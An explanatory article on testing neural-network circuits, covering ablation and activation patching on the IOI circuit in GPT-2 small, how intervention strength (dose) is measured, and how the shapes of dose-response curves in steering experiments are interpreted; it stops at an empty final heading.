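# Dose-response and mediation tests of circuits in neural networks

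## What is a circuit claim, and what does ablating one component show?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Its findings are often circuits. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections among them, that together produce one particular behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Researchers most often check a circuit by ablation, which means overwriting one component's output with something uninformative and measuring how much of the behaviour disappears.

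Ablating one component tests only part of a circuit claim, because the claim is that components act on one another in a stated order. Experimenters can test the rest in two further ways. In a dose-response test, they vary the strength of an intervention and examine the shape of the response. In a mediation test, they check whether an upstream component has its effect through a downstream one.

### Inside a transformer

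Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

At each token position, the model keeps a long vector of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing and only carries information from earlier layers to later ones.

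A layer has two parts. The attention heads come first, and their job is to move information between positions: a head at one token looks back over the earlier tokens, gives each a weight, and copies over a transformed version of what it finds there. Where a head looks depends on two sets of vectors, the queries (computed at the position doing the looking) and the keys (computed at the positions it might look at). What it copies depends on a third set, the values. The heads of one layer work in parallel and add their outputs independently. After them comes the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), a bank of neurons that transforms the information at each position without moving it anywhere. For a model with twelve heads per layer, and leaving aside a rescaling step before each read, the arithmetic of one layer is

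z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x_next = z + MLP(z)

where x is the stream as it enters the layer, each h is the output of one head, and z is the stream that the MLP reads.

Because the heads' outputs are added to the residual stream, an experimenter can remove or replace one head's output without changing the others in that layer. Each head's output also stays in the stream, where every later component can read it. It can therefore reach the final logits directly, through later components, or both, and the architecture doesn't determine which.

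Here, "component" means any unit on which one can intervene. Some components, such as heads, MLP layers and neurons, are part of the model's architecture. Others are features, which are directions in the model's activations that each tend to represent one thing. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few such directions, or with a transcoder, which uses a similar sum to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

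### The standard example: indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Researchers keep returning to the paper's own example, a circuit in GPT-2 small, which is a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

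The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". John, the subject, occurs twice, while Mary, the indirect object, occurs once. A simple procedure that finds the names, discards the repeated one, and outputs the one that remains solves the task. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure, and they sort the heads into seven groups. Heads are usually labeled by layer and then head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

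| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal that the name has repeated |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" onto the token that follows its first occurrence |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", find that following token, and so detect the repeat by another road |
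| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, pick up the signal from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, look at "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Look at names in the same way, but write against the name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are out of action |

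The table already contains the three things that anyone who proposes a circuit asserts. There is a list of members: these 26 heads matter for the task and the other 118 matter much less. There is an order, since the S-inhibition heads have nothing to pass on until the earlier groups have detected the repeat, and they affect the answer by changing where the name movers look. And each component has a sign. The name movers push the answer towards Mary, while 10.7 and 11.10 push it away. (Why a model should contain heads that work against the right answer is unclear. Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge against confident mistakes.)

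They identified these roles by hand, working backwards from the output and combining several kinds of evidence for each group. For the name movers, they measured how much the heads attend to "Mary" from the last token (0.59 on average, out of a maximum of 1), then tested whether the heads copy names in general. When they simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they replaced the heads' output with output from altered sentences and found that it carries both the identity and the position of the repeated name, with position mattering more.

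The claim has limits, most of which Wang and colleagues state. It covers only attention heads, but the heads do not produce the behavior alone, since removing the first MLP layer reverses the model's preference between the two names, and so does removing all the later MLP layers together. When Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its performance on their main measure, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) adds that the circuit is a blueprint at the level of heads and leaves open what the underlying computations mean.

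The IOI circuit is also an early result on a model that was small even in 2022. Researchers still use it because few other circuits have been studied by hand this closely. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call it the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model because it was discovered manually and described in detail. The task is also convenient to work with. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the right answer is a single token and the sentence templates vary along controlled dimensions. *ObserverBench* (2026) takes the name mover, backup and negative groups as known, and uses them to test methods for predicting what an intervention will do. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) also runs interventions on the same model and task. Failure to recover the known structure of IOI is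 evidence against a method, but success there is little evidence about how it would do on a model thousands of times larger.

### The outcome measure and the pair of prompts

To say that a component matters, one needs a number that moves. For IOI the usual choice is the logit difference:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

Over 100,000 sentences Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56. On a sentence with exactly that value the model makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. Mary outscored John 99.3% of the time. (The audit in *Reading Task Failure* puts GPT-2 small's accuracy at roughly 80%. The figures need not conflict, because 99.3% counts only the contest between the two names, and the model's average probability for Mary, with the whole vocabulary in play, is 49%.)

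Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference over the alternatives. If a component makes every name more likely, its effects on the two logits cancel out, so the measure isolates the part of the computation that determines the choice between Mary and John. The logit difference is also close to linear in what the components write to the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. However, if the model currently favours John, an intervention that merely damages the model will pull the two logits together and look like an improvement, so the individual logits are worth checking.

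Most experiments also compare two prompts. The model shows the behaviour on the clean prompt, and the counterfactual partner matches that prompt except in the respect under study. The choice of partner determines what the experiment can detect. If the partner swaps John and Mary throughout, a name still repeats, so a component that only detects repeats may hardly change. If the partner has three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"), the repeat disappears too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by the damage done when each took its value from the partner prompt. Induction head 5.5 ranked second with three-name partners, but none of the four induction heads made the top 26 with name-swapped partners.

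### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Take name mover 9.9 and suppose we want to know what the model loses without it. There are three common ways to remove it.

Zero ablation sets the head's output to a vector of zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant background, and removing it would then disturb the model in ways unrelated to Mary and John. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, warns that zero ablation by construction puts the network outside its normal range of activity.

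Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Their reference sentences had three unrelated names, and they averaged within each template to keep the grammar fixed. For head 9.9, the average preserves the information that the head is outputting some name, but not which one. Ordinary IOI sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the fact of repetition and made the heads that detect it look less important than they are.

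Resample ablation replaces the head's value with the one it takes on another input, such as the sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol. Unlike an average, this is a value the head actually produces on ordinary text. But the result depends on which sentence the experimenter draws, so the experimenter needs many draws.

### Activation patching in two directions

Resample ablation with a matched partner prompt is one half of a more general technique, activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the other prompt while overwriting a chosen component's activation with the stored value, and observes how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching between them preserves that shared information and picks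 out the components that distinguish the landmarks. Zeroing the same components would disrupt the shared information too.

The patch can go either way. In noising, the model runs on the clean prompt and one component gets its counterfactual value. For the landmarks, one runs the Colosseum sentence, gives an MLP layer its output from the Louvre sentence, and sees whether "Rome" loses ground. In denoising, the model runs on the counterfactual prompt and one component gets its clean value: one runs the Louvre sentence, gives the layer its Colosseum output, and sees whether "Rome" comes back. In terms of the logit difference,

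noising effect = LD(clean run) − LD(clean run, component at its counterfactual value)

denoising effect = LD(counterfactual run, component at its clean value) − LD(counterfactual run)

The noising and denoising effects of the same head can differ greatly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both for every head in the IOI circuit, over 1,000 prompt pairs with three-name partners. For name mover 9.9, the noising effect is 0.29 and the denoising effect is 2.58. For S-inhibition head 8.6, the noising effect is 1.21, the largest of all 144 heads, and the denoising effect is effectively zero (−0.02).

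The proposed roles explain part of the reason. The clean output of 9.9 contains the answer, so pasting it into a run about Alice, Bob and Carol adds "Mary". The clean output of 8.6 contains a signal to ignore John, which is of no use in a sentence without John or Mary. The reason noising 9.9 has so small an effect is less obvious, and involves how a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

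Heimersheim and Nanda read noising as a test of whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether restoring it is sufficient. Both terms need qualification. In their toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head that carries "Nobel" forward and a later neuron that combines it with "Peace". Denoising only the neuron restores the answer, even though the head is equally part of the mechanism, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution. So a component can be "sufficient" in this sense just because it comes late in the chain.

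### One outcome, one strength, one component

An ablation result is the clean logit difference minus the ablated one. For head 8.6, resample ablation gives 1.21, about a third of the model's usual margin between the two names. This is causal evidence that changing the head from its usual value to one particular other value lowers the logit difference by that much when every other component is free to respond as it normally would. But it covers only one outcome, at one strength, for one component. It can also mislead as a measure of importance. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up most of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

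A single ablation also doesn't show how the effect varies with strength. Suppose that removing a head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5, and that we now move its output only halfway to its ablated value. If the response is proportional, the logit difference falls by 0.5. If small changes have no effect below some threshold, it may not fall at all, and if most of the harm comes early, it may fall by nearly the whole 1.0. The full ablation is compatible with all of these. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply this point to self-repair. They argue that a deletion "is a single point" and cannot distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that had been responding in proportion all along. They add that the experimenter does not choose the point. Zero, mean and resample ablation each move a component by an amount that depends on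 the data and differs between prompts, so two studies that both report "ablating" the same head may have applied quite different strengths.

The ablation also doesn't show how 8.6 affects the output. According to the circuit claim, 8.6 matters because it changes where the name movers attend. A loss of 1.21 fits that claim, but it would fit equally well if 8.6 directly lowered the score for "John" in the output, without involving the name movers. If ablating the name movers also causes a loss, that shows they matter too, but not whether 8.6 acts through them. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general problem. Component A may affect the output through component B, or A may affect the output directly while B reads A and strengthens or cancels its signal. Patching whole components one at a time gives the same result in both cases.

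## How is the strength of an intervention measured?

Varying the strength of an intervention requires a scale with a unit and a point that means "no change". The signed strength on that scale is the dose, and plotting the outcome against it gives a dose-response curve. Four kinds of scale are common. In the table, h is a vector of activations, such as the residual stream; a is the activation of a single component, such as a neuron or a feature; x is the clean prompt; and x′ is its counterfactual partner.

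| Intervention | New value | No change at | Meaning of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector v | h + αv | α = 0 | One length of v |
| Multiply the activation | f × a | f = 1 | The component's own activation on that prompt |
| Clamp to a reference | c × a_ref | A different c for each prompt | The reference value |
| Move towards the counterfactual | a(x) + k[a(x′) − a(x)] | k = 0 | The whole gap between the two prompts |

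### Adding, multiplying and clamping

The vector in the first row is usually the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of text, such as flattering and honest answers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) scales this difference to length 1, so α is a distance in activation space. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps the original length, so α = 1 adds the whole difference between a prompt about some concept and a baseline of 152 neutral words. If that difference has length 40, then α = 1 under the second convention has the same strength as α = 40 under the first. The first study also adds its vector at every token position, while the second adds it only at the last token of the prompt. Specifying a dose therefore requires the vector's length, the layer and the token positions as well as the coefficient.

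Multiplying a component's output by a factor changes its size but not its direction, unless the factor is negative, which reverses the direction. A factor of 0 is zero ablation, 0.5 halves the output and 2 doubles it. This suits a circuit claim well, since halving the output of name mover 9.9 tests the head's own contribution at half strength. The drawback is that the same factor produces changes of different sizes on different prompts. Doubling a large activation is a large change, but no factor has any effect on an activation of zero.

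Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, used multiplication across a whole model. They point out that circuit discovery usually zeroes or corrupts components, which is all-or-nothing, whereas scaling is continuous. Their formula is

h′ = h × (1 + βs)

where s is a number learned for each location in the model and β is a dose shared by all of them. At β = 0 nothing changes, and reversing the sign of β reverses the intervention. They trained the s values so that the model would prefer the right answer at β = 1 and the wrong one at β = −1, while changing few locations and leaving other tokens alone. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, intervening once per layer at each token takes 912 such numbers. Learning a separate vector to add at each of the same places takes 1,459,200.

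On GPT-2 small, the two methods did about equally well at trading off flipped answers against side effects on other tokens. The vectors did better in a separate comparison at fixed settings. On new prompts of the same form, the scaled model fell short of flipping the answer by 1.57 logits on average (summed over the two signs of β), compared with 0.12 for the added vectors. The tasks were synthetic and the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. The dose at a given β also depends on how s was set. When Stoehr and colleagues used importance scores from other methods as the s values, one method's scores were on a much larger scale, so β = 1 was a much larger dose.

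Clamping sets a feature's activation to a chosen multiple c of a reference value, such as the feature's highest activation on a sample of ordinary text. If the reference is 10, clamping at c = 1 raises the activation by 9 on a prompt where it was 1, but by only 1 on a prompt where it was 9. Adding a vector instead makes the same change on every prompt, so the final activations differ. A curve averaged over many prompts can therefore look different under the two methods even if the model responds to the feature in the same way.

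### A scale based on paired prompts

The fourth method takes its unit from the model's own activations. At k = 0 the component keeps its clean value, at k = 1 it has its counterfactual value (an ordinary activation patch), and at k = ½ it is halfway between. Ahmad and colleagues recentre this scale on the midpoint. They define

m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

Here m is the part of the activation that the two prompts share and Δ is the contrast between them. A dose of λ sets the component to

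a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

One can also start from a value v that an experimenter writes into the component, and work out which dose it amounts to. Setting v = m − (λ/2)Δ and solving for λ gives

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

If v is the clean value a(x), then m − v is half of Δ and the dose is +1. If v is the counterfactual value a(x′), then m − v is minus half of Δ and the dose is −1. At the midpoint the dose is 0, and the activation no longer indicates which prompt the model is reading. The two versions of the scale are related by λ = 1 − 2k, so one unit of λ is half the gap between the clean and counterfactual values. Doses below −1 move the activation past the counterfactual value, and doses above +1 move it past the clean value.

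The component's activation might be 6 on the clean prompt and 2 on the counterfactual in one pair of prompts, and 5 and 4 in another.

| Clean, counterfactual | m | Δ | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from clamping to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 4 | −4 | 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2 | 2(4 − 4)/(−4) = 0 |
| 5, 4 | 4.5 | −1 | 2(4.5 − 0)/(−1) = −9 | 2(4.5 − 4)/(−1) = −1 |

In the first pair, zero ablation moves the activation by 6 when the gap between the prompts is 4, so it goes 1.5 times the distance to the counterfactual. In the second pair, it goes five times the distance. Clamping the activation to 4 in both pairs gives smaller doses, but they still differ, because this removes the contrast from the first pair and makes a full swap in the second. The average effect of "ablating" this component therefore mixes very different doses that the experimenter didn't choose.

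The sign of the dose depends on which prompt of the pair one starts from. If the clean activation is 2 and the counterfactual is 6, zero ablation is a dose of +2, because it moves the component further from its counterfactual value. Zero ablation removes the difference between the two prompts by setting the component to zero on both, but zero is outside the range between their original values, and the shared part m is removed too. Ahmad and colleagues add that if later components respond linearly, no constant value can reverse the contrast. Reversing it requires an intervention that moves the component in opposite directions on the two prompts, as interventions on the λ scale do.

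### Where ordinary ablations fall

Ahmad and colleagues applied this arithmetic to a few neurons that carry about half of the effect when four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted.

Zero ablation gives a dose of 2m/Δ, which is 0 only when the midpoint m is 0. This is reportedly rare for neurons specialised for a task.

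Mean ablation gives a dose of 2(m − ā)/Δ, where ā is the average over the reference set. In the worked example, averaging all four activations gives ā = 4.25, so the dose is +0.125 for the clean prompt at 6 and −0.5 for the one at 5. Taking the other member of each pair as the clean prompt reverses the signs, so the average dose over all four prompts is 0 even though no single prompt has a dose of 0. In general, the average dose is 2q − 1, where q is the share of the reference set that belongs to the same class as the clean prompt. If q is 0.8, the average dose is +0.6, and the ablation leaves most of the signal in place. If q is 1, the average dose is +1, which means no change. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would cause the same problem. Even with a balanced set, single pairs can get extreme doses when their contrast is small. Ahmad and colleagues found doses with magnitudes as large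 as 5.1.

When resample ablation draws donors from a balanced pool of true and false statements, a donor of the same class gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, and a donor of the opposite class gives a dose near −1. An even split between +1 and −1 has a variance of 1, and differences among donors add to it. The measured variances ranged from 1.35 to 2.48. If the donors are arbitrary text, the average dose depends on the neuron's usual activation. For a neuron that is normally close to zero, this is effectively zero ablation with added noise.

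These placements follow from the definitions, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the conversion as a change of variable. Whether equal doses have equal effects has to be tested empirically. They may not, because λ measures a fraction of the gap. A dose of −1 moves the first component in the example by 4 and the second by 1, so the two interventions aren't equivalent if later layers respond to the amount. For this reason, the raw change is worth recording along with λ. Pairs with almost no contrast also need care, because dividing by a tiny Δ makes the dose of any fixed ablation very large.

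The λ scale is also exact only for a single number. A head's output is a vector. It can be moved part of the way to its counterfactual value, but zero and the average usually lie off the straight line between the original and counterfactual values, so they have a λ only if the experimenter picks a direction and measures position along it. With more than two possible answers, later components may depend on different directions, so the same clamp can be a different dose for each of them.

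### Why equal coefficients are not equal doses

Many experiments that add a vector have no partner prompt for each input, so λ isn't available. Researchers then often compare layers or models at the same α, which is risky because the residual stream differs in size between them. Components rescale the stream before they read it, so the effect of an added vector depends partly on how large it is relative to everything else there. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the stream after the last layer as

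h_final = h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of what the later layers write once the vector is present. The experimenter sets only the middle term.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Look Before You Steer*, using Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They selected 100 features related to refusal at each of three layers and added each feature's direction to the residual stream at coefficients up to 20. Using 100 prompts about safety topics, they recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. At layer 20, 88 features produced this increase, and at layer 22, 73 did, with a median coefficient of 3 at both layers. At layer 24, the model's output degenerated so badly that they left the results out of their main analysis. They attribute this to the size of the residual stream, which had a norm, or length, of about 188 at layer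 24 and 75 at layer 22, so that the same coefficients applied "approximately 2.5× more force".

The residual stream's norms at layers 22 and 24 show that the same coefficient is a different dose at each layer, but the conclusion about force doesn't follow from the paper's formula, which adds αv. If v has length 1, then α = 10 adds a vector of length 10, which is 13% of the stream's length at layer 22 and only 5% at layer 24, so the push is relatively weaker at layer 24. The force would be 2.5 times greater at layer 24 if the code also multiplied α by the norm. The added vector would then be the same fraction of the stream at both layers, so its size alone still wouldn't explain why only layer 24 broke down.

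Two vectors of the same length in the same layer can also differ in how much else they change. Adding α times one feature's direction moves the stream along any similar direction too, by α times the cosine of the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.4, a coefficient of 5 moves the stream by 2 along the neighbouring direction. Khan and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours generally needed smaller coefficients. The relationship was clearest in layer 20 of the larger Gemma-2-9B, where the rank correlation between crowding and the coefficient needed was −0.55. Crowding predicts the order of the coefficients better than their size, and the relationship was absent among the features that responded in Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba.

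The usual remedy for differences between layers is to state the dose as a fraction of the stream's length. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does this because the norm grows with model size, so a fixed α would be a weaker push in a larger model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) recomputes the length at every token and tests fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, first rescales the vectors for different behaviours to a common length within each layer. He runs the experiment in units of α and also reports

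η = |α| × (length of the vector) / (average length of the stream)

With a vector of length 5 and a stream of average length 100, α = 2 gives η = 0.1.

Measuring doses as a fraction of the stream's length makes them comparable, but it doesn't show which doses are realistic. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a vision-language model, found stream norms of roughly 244 to 391 at three layers where the contrast vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. One stream length was therefore about seven times as large as any contrast in the data, and the study rejected it as a unit on the expectation that it would produce degenerate output. On that model, a sweep in steps of 0.1 stream lengths would reach about 0.7 of a natural contrast at its first step, and every later dose would exceed one natural contrast. For testing a circuit, a unit based on natural contrasts is usually better, with the fraction of the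 stream reported next to it.

### Choosing the range and spacing

For a component with paired prompts, the obvious starting range is λ from +1 to −1. The model produces the values at both ends, although the values in between may be rare. Ahmad and colleagues used +1, +½, 0, −½ and −1, followed by −3, −5 and −7. They fitted a straight line to the results at +1, 0 and −1, then checked whether it predicted the results at the two half-steps. A line fits any two doses perfectly, so detecting a bend takes at least three, and doses left out of the fit test the line more fairly than the doses used to fit it. Doses beyond −1 can show where a response levels off, but they are also more likely to damage the model.

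When the best layer is unknown, testing every dose at every layer takes many runs. Raj first ran all layers at doses of α = −1 and α = +1 and found the one where the two results differed most. He then tested the nine layers around it at nine doses, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. This avoids many of those runs, but the first pass can miss a layer that responds only to larger doses, or one where positive and negative doses change the outcome in the same direction.

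If the effective range is also unknown, doses that grow by multiples cover a wider range than doses that grow in equal steps. Khan and colleagues used 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. At layer 20 of the smaller model, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at 2, 3 or 5. A recorded value of 5 shows only that the true threshold is above 3 and at most 5, so extra doses between 1 and 5 would have been more informative than the ones below 1. The highest dose can also be too low. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 features never reached the threshold, yet refusals fell substantially when the experimenters applied a coefficient of −20. Those features did affect refusal, but the positive doses were too small to meet the criterion. Khan and colleagues recommend choosing the range separately for each layer.

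A sweep should also include a run at the no-change dose. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used its α = 0 run to check whether the steering software reproduced the original responses, since any discrepancy would otherwise look like an effect of steering. After a coarse first pass, further doses are most useful where the outcome changes fastest. If the logit difference falls by 0.1 between λ = +1 and 0, and by 0.9 between 0 and −½, more runs in the second interval can distinguish a sudden drop from a steep slope. Those runs need new prompts, because a dose chosen for its large effect on one set of prompts will tend to look stronger on that set than it is. Raj fixed each dose before testing it on new examples, and the effects kept nearly the same ranking by size (rank correlation 0.945).

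## What do the shapes of dose-response curves mean?

A mechanism restricts the shapes that its dose-response curve can take. If name mover head 9.9 simply adds "Mary" to the output, then halving what it writes should roughly halve its direct effect on the logit difference, and a sudden jump would be evidence against this explanation. Inferring the mechanism from the curve is less reliable, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve, and the shape also depends on the outcome measure and the range of doses.

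### Logits and probabilities

The same intervention can give a straight line in logits and a curve in probabilities. If only Mary and John compete, Mary's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−LD))

Suppose the logit difference starts at 4 and each unit of dose lowers it by 2.

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Probability of Mary | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

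The logit difference falls by the same amount at every step, while the probability falls by 0.10, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.10. Someone who recorded only the probabilities might conclude that the intervention has little effect until a critical dose. The slope of the probability against the logit difference is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in the middle of the curve and about 0.02 at its ends, and the bend reverses at p = ½. (*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses the same expansion to estimate how an added vector changes the chance that a feature is active.) A bend that appears in the probability but not in the logit difference comes from the conversion between them, so it isn't evidence about the circuit.

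Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this relationship on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would make statements typical of certain personas, such as a psychopathic one, and measured the probability of the answer that fits the persona. They varied both the strength m of an added vector and the number N of example answers in the prompt, and fitted

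log-odds = a·m + b + γN^c

where a, b, γ and c are constants. The log-odds are therefore linear in the dose and the probability is S-shaped. When they fitted the formula on some strengths and predicted the others, predictions and measurements correlated at 0.98, averaged over five personas. The probability itself was roughly linear for strengths between −1 and 1 and levelled off outside that range. The fit is to averages over many questions, though, and Bigelow and colleagues restricted it to strengths where the response keeps moving in one direction. At larger strengths the pattern breaks down.

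### Straight lines and S-curves

If every step between the component and the output only adds or rescales its inputs, the logit difference should change in a straight line with the dose. A straight line is evidence against a component or pathway that switches on at a critical dose. But nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, so a line between λ = +1 and +½ is weak evidence, while one that continues to −1 is much stronger.

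An S-curve in the logit difference suggests that some intermediate step has a lower and an upper limit. Attention is an obvious candidate because a head's attention weights add up to 1. If a name mover's attention is split between Mary and John, the weight on Mary follows a logistic curve in the difference between their scores. The S-inhibition heads are supposed to work by changing those scores. If scaling the output of 8.6 shifts the scores steadily, the name movers' attention should follow part of an S-curve, and so should their contribution to the logit difference. If 8.6 instead lowered the logit of "John" directly, the response should be closer to a line. The shape is therefore relevant to the claimed route, but a nearly straight response wouldn't rule that route out, because 8.6 alone may move the attention only along the middle of the S-curve, which is almost straight.

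### Thresholds

In a threshold curve, small doses have almost no effect, and then the response rises quickly. A neuron that stays near zero until its input is large enough can produce this shape, as can an attention head that switches from one token to another. A threshold is evidence against a purely additive route.

Whole networks show the same pattern. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the residual stream after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output barely changed within some regions and changed sharply at the boundaries between them. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries sharpened with training and model size. A path between two prompts usually crossed one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of neuron gates changed sign along the way. So a sharp step in the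 output is not good evidence that any particular neuron has switched.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far one can push the stream before it leaves such a flat region. They rotated the activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded how far the stream moved at the second-to-last layer. The dose was the angle of rotation, and the response was the median over 30 short pieces of web text. For each pair of directions, they found the largest response each direction produced on its own, set a threshold at half the smaller one, and recorded the angle at which the response passed it.

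Showing that a flat region exists requires the whole curve. The angle at which the effect reaches half its maximum isn't enough, since a straight line also gets there at some angle. The curve's shape also depends on the outcome measure. KL divergence, a common measure of how far the output probabilities have moved, starts at its minimum of zero and normally grows with the square of a small dose, so its curve starts flat even when the logits change in proportion to the dose.

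Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the flat regions come from error correction, in which the network suppresses small disturbances but lets real features through. If so, a push along one feature should leave the flat region sooner than an equally large push split between two. They measure this difference with an exponent, which is 2 if only the size of the push matters and higher if pushes along single features leave sooner. The exponent was 2.40 for directions representing wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B. At that value, if the two directions are equally effective on their own, an even mixture has to go about 6% further than either one to leave the region, measured by the sine of the angle. The exponent was around 2.3 for similar directions across six models and about 2 for random ones. These results are consistent with error correction, though the advantage of single features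 is modest and nobody knows the true features of these models.

### Plateaus

A plateau at high doses may mean that the attention weight has reached 1, that the downstream components have no more signal to lose, or that the outcome has reached the limit of its scale. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses levelled off at doses beyond −1.

A curve that is flat everywhere may mean that the component has no effect, or that the outcome was already near its limit. In the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, the behaviour stayed near its maximum at every steering strength after prompts with many examples, but the same steering vector had clear effects after shorter prompts. Logit differences help here because they have no fixed maximum, unlike probabilities and success rates.

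### Rise then fall

A curve that rises and then falls must come from at least two processes. One possibility is that answers compete. For example, "happy" may become more likely at first and then lose probability to "ecstatic", even though the logit for "happy" keeps rising. Another is that the intervention has a useful effect at low doses but does damage at high ones. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) used steering to raise the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two reasoning benchmarks, but accuracy had started to fall by 0.5, the largest strength tested. The paper attributes the fall to distorted representations, which is plausible, but an accuracy curve cannot show that this is the cause.

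Whether the fall appears depends on what the experimenter measures and over what range of strengths. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts resisted ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 shifted the logit difference for almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. The logit difference alone would have made this look like a success. For its later experiments, *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) chose the largest strength at which performance was still rising. This is sensible for steering a model, but a researcher who kept only strengths up to that point would report a rising curve for a response that later falls.

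Discarding unusable outputs can also hide a fall in the curve. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards gratitude while it answered questionnaires as 100 different people. Self-reported gratitude rose at each of four doses, which ranged from 1.8 to 3.9. The increase matched the effect of actually writing about a grateful memory at a dose of about 2.7 and exceeded it at higher doses. But only 72% of the questionnaires were readable at the top dose (77% in a parallel experiment on lack of control), so the last point on each curve is based only on the readable ones.

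### Changes of sign

If positive doses raise the outcome and negative doses lower it, the response changes sign at the no-change dose, as expected if the component carries a signed quantity. If positive and negative doses both lower the outcome, the intervention is probably disrupting the computation rather than moving a quantity up and down.

A reversal at some other dose suggests that two effects of opposite sign are adding up. One might be larger at first and then level off while the other keeps growing. A straight line can also cross zero, so a change of sign isn't evidence of a switch. As Ahmad and colleagues weakened an upstream signal in Gemma-2-9B, one downstream neuron's effect on the model's answer went from −2.1 to +3.9 logits.

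Sometimes the whole response has the wrong sign. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reviews earlier work that found some concepts to be "anti-steerable", meaning that adding the vector reduces the behaviour it was meant to increase. This is evidence against the interpretation of the vector, at least for those inputs, but it doesn't show that the component is unimportant.

### A theory of steering curves

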